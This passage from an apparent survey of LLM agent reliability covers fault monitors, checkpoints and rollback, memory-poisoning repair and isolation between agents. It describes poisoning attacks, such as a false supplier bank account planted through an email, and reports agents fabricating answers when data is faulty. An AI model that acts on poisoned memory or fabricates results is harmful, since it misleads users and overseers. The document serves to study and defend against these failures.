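The weakest agents gained most. Llama 3.1 8B went from 19% correct to 39%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may come from its advice rather than the checks. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Every run had a planned fault, so the results don't show how often the monitor would reject correct answers in ordinary work.

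The monitor helped least with truncated data, lowering the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It responds only to error messages, so it did not intervene in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating doesn't help either, because a total computed from half the rows is correct for those rows. Only an independent check, such as comparing the row count with the expected number, would reveal that rows are missing.

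The study also shows that models are unreliable judges of an agent's behaviour. Two models sorted 216 runs into categories such as retry loops, drift and fabrication, and agreed on 67% (a kappa of 0.58). When the same models compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94% (a kappa of 0.91). Kaynar and colleagues therefore report results based on the answers. A deployed monitor rarely has a known correct answer, which is another reason to give it checks that code can run.

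### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that state. How to do each depends on what the agent is changing.

| | Before the work | During the work | If the result is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Copy the folder | The agent edits the copy | Move the changes to the original | Discard the copy |
| Database | Open a transaction | Other users don't see the changes | Commit the transaction | Roll it back |
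| Memory | Keep the current version of each entry | Save new entries as drafts | Make the drafts active | Discard the drafts |

A change is easy to undo until the last step makes it permanent. After that, restoring an old copy of a database would also erase whatever other people have entered since that copy was made.

Memory can be rolled back only if the old versions still exist. Rafique and Bindschaedler built a harness layer to preserve information through compaction, and it also helps with rollback. It accepts updates that add to an entry, merge with it or create a new version, and it rejects destructive overwrites. It records where each update came from but doesn't check whether the update is true.

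Restoring memory also means restoring the right version. In an example from *MemTxn* (2026), a shop's return policy changes from 14 to 30 days, and the memory system marks the 30-day version as active. A fault then makes the system point to a third version that doesn't exist. Deleting the broken pointer would repair the database but leave the agent with no return policy. MemTxn instead restores the saved state, in which the 30-day policy is active.

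*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies rollback to agents that repair faults in cloud systems. The harness scores the severity of the system's problems, based on alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. It records the system's state, lets the agent run up to 20 commands and then scores the severity again. If the severity is higher than at the start, the harness undoes the commands in reverse order. The severity can rise temporarily without triggering a rollback. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the harness keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the harness undoes the change, which brings the severity back to 15.

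Rollback works only if every command can be undone. STRATUS therefore refuses destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent can make changes at a time, which rules out parallel repairs. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. The researchers credit the ability to undo a failed repair and try another. But STRATUS also differs from those agents in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rollback.

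*Atomix* (2026) compared recovery methods on the same 30 simulated retail tasks. With faults injected at a 30% rate, agents completed 57% of the tasks cleanly when the harness retried failed calls, reversed unwanted changes and blocked duplicates. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, or one task fewer. Six other methods, including no recovery and a simpler form of rollback, reached 0% to 7%. A clean result meant no duplicates or leftover changes, so some tasks counted as failures may have looked successful to the user.

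*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of them and almost no measurements of whether recovery works.

### Actions that survive a rollback

A rollback can't recall a sent email or make someone forget a leaked password. A refund can compensate for a payment, but only if the recipient cooperates or the bank can reverse the payment.

One solution is to delay such actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, the harness checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them all. Checking them together can catch a problem that no single step reveals, such as a secret key that passes from a log into a summary and then into a Slack message.

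In 45 risky workflows that the researchers built, Cordon stopped every harmful action in time, while defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14. The evidence for rollback itself comes from five scripted failures, after which all 15 checks on resuming the work passed. The median rollback took about 4 milliseconds. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. But an outbox can't help when the next step depends on a response. For example, an agent that must book a flight before choosing a hotel needs the airline's confirmation during the task.

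A rollback can cause harm if an action has already taken effect outside the system. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before a bank transfer, the agent may make the transfer again. It may also resend an email after the harness clears its context. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that the bank may not detect the repeated transfer, because the model may generate a new reference number. *AgentRewind* (2026) proposes restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping notes from earlier attempts. Those notes would need to include any payment already made.

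Restoring old state can also restore outdated permissions. A checkpoint might record that the agent has scanned a file for malware, although someone has since replaced the file. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that restoring a checkpoint correctly doesn't guarantee a secure recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of five agent frameworks in which rollback led to a skipped malware check, unauthorised mail forwarding and a double payment. The harness should therefore repeat security checks and approvals after a rollback.

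### Tracing what a false entry has influenced

On Monday, an assistant reads an email that falsely claims a printing company has a new bank account, and saves the claim. On Wednesday, the harness condenses all notes about suppliers into one summary, which includes the account. On Friday morning, the assistant uses the summary to write a checklist of month-end payments. That afternoon, the printing company calls about an unpaid invoice.

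Deleting Monday's entry would leave the false account in the summary and the checklist. Searching for the account number might find both, but would miss a reworded note such as "use the printer's updated details". Restoring Sunday's memory would remove all three entries, along with everything true the assistant learned during the week.

A more precise repair requires the harness to have recorded which entries each new one drew on. It can then work through the consequences in order:

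1. Deactivate Monday's entry.
2. Follow the recorded links to the summary and the checklist, and deactivate them too.
3. Rebuild the summary from its remaining sources, then rebuild the checklist from the new summary.
4. List any payments or emails based on these entries, so that a person can deal with them.

In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that makes such repairs. It deactivates everything derived from a withdrawn entry, marks summaries for rebuilding and logs any action it can't reverse. New entries start as drafts, and the harness blocks irreversible actions while drafts are pending.

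The researchers tested MemTX against eight alternatives on 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without. It succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and ranked first on four of five models. On GPT-5.5 it came slightly behind an alternative that could also withdraw derived entries (75.6% against 77.8%). Switching off the tracing lowered success by about 11 percentage points on each of two models. The researchers wrote the cases to test this kind of system, so the results don't show how often tracing would help in everyday use. MemTX's token use was up to 14% above the range of the alternatives.

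A stricter rule reduced success more. It had the harness allow irreversible actions only if memory held at least one entry that had passed every check. When the rule applied to all work and memory started without such an entry, success fell by up to 9 points, and by up to 30 points on a harder set of cases.

Tracing fails when an entry isn't linked to its source. In one group of the harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases with every memory system, and GPT-5.5 failed because it never declared where the information came from. A harness could link each new entry to everything in the context when the agent wrote it. That would catch the copying, but it would also connect many unrelated entries, so one false entry could force the harness to rebuild most of the memory.

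### How well repair works

If no links exist, the user can ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. After a successful poisoning, the agent received a request to repair its memory, without being told which entry was false. On average, agents removed or neutralised the false information in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the legitimate entries they needed in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

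Counting only removed entries would therefore make these repairs look much better than they were. A lost preference or phone number can make later tasks fail, and the user may not connect the failure with the repair. The results also varied widely. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired the memory completely in 93% of cases, while Hermes did so in 24%.

If entries are removed by origin, the model doesn't have to judge them. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. The score combined how much poison a procedure removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. The best procedure, deleting all entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64 out of 1. It removed every type of poison except instructions embedded in a legitimate entry from a trusted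 source. No automatic procedure could remove those without also destroying the true information, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

Partial repair may achieve little when several false entries support one another. In tests of *MemAudit*, a method for finding poisoned entries after an attack, the attack stopped working after repair if no other poisoned entries remained. At a contamination ratio of 25%, the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after repair, depending on the model.

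Filtering records by source doesn't help when the agent itself makes the errors. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment without an attacker, in which an agent read its own records and wrote new ones based on them. False records eventually made up 99% of the store. The agent wrote all the false records added after the start, so a rule against untrusted sources would have removed none of them.

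### Separate memory for users and tasks

If each user has a separate memory, a false entry in one can't affect another user's answers. Commercial systems commonly work this way. According to *Isolated but Exposed*, ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to a user's account. Mem0 keeps all memories in the same database, labels each with a user, agent, session and application, and filters them when it searches. Mem0's protection therefore depends on every search using the right filter.

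*Secure agent memory and state*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), places memory shared across users, agents or sessions at the lowest of five maturity levels. It recommends separating memory by user and session, validating everything that enters it (including messages between agents) and keeping an append-only history so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. At the fourth level, other agents receive an alert to quarantine affected entries. AWS gives no figures for how much any of these measures reduces errors or attacks, or affects completed tasks.

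Separation by task can protect a single user. If the assistant keeps its notes on suppliers apart from its notes on a family holiday, a false claim in a travel email won't come up when it pays an invoice. But the user may have to state the same preference twice. Separating every session is the same as having no memory, and the assistant built by Piet and colleagues failed most of its tasks without memory. A compromise is to share a few entries that the user has confirmed, such as a preference for morning meetings, and keep everything else within its task.

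Giving tasks separate memories doesn't isolate them if they share other resources. The agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) had no deliberate isolation between tasks, and successive tools shared one context. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) looked at 14 deployments and found shared folders, accounts and web applications that could carry information between supposedly separate sessions. Two agents with separate browsers can still leave messages for each other if both log in to the same account. Sharing also complicates rollback, and *ACRFence* lists reports that the undo function in Cursor, a coding tool, reverted the work of unrelated agents.

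### Barriers between agents

When several agents work on one task, each can keep its drafts in a private folder and share only results that have been checked. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a group of mathematical research agents that each have their own directory for this purpose, and argues that this contains faulty reasoning before other agents can build on it.

Controlled tests of that argument are scarce. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists isolation between agents and the spread of failures across boundaries among the less systematically studied topics. Li and colleagues ran the closest comparison, varying whether agents could read one another's unfinished entries. When they could, task success fell to 68.9%, and agents read an unfinished entry about once in every nine cases. Hiding unfinished entries prevented this, and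 stricter settings brought no further improvement in scripted cases. The test used shared memory and a fixed script, so it provides little evidence about how errors spread when agents exchange messages freely.

A barrier can also increase the number of errors, because agents that can't share results have to repeat work. Suppose three agents need the same exchange rate, and each lookup has an independent 5% chance of being wrong.

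| | One shared lookup | Three separate lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one agent has a wrong rate | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that all three have a wrong rate | 5% | 0.01% |

If the task needs all three agents to be right, separate lookups make failure more likely unless someone compares the results. A comparison will reveal a single wrong rate because it will differ from the other two. But if the lookups share a cause of error, such as a faulty server, all three agents may get the same wrong rate, and their agreement would make it look reliable.
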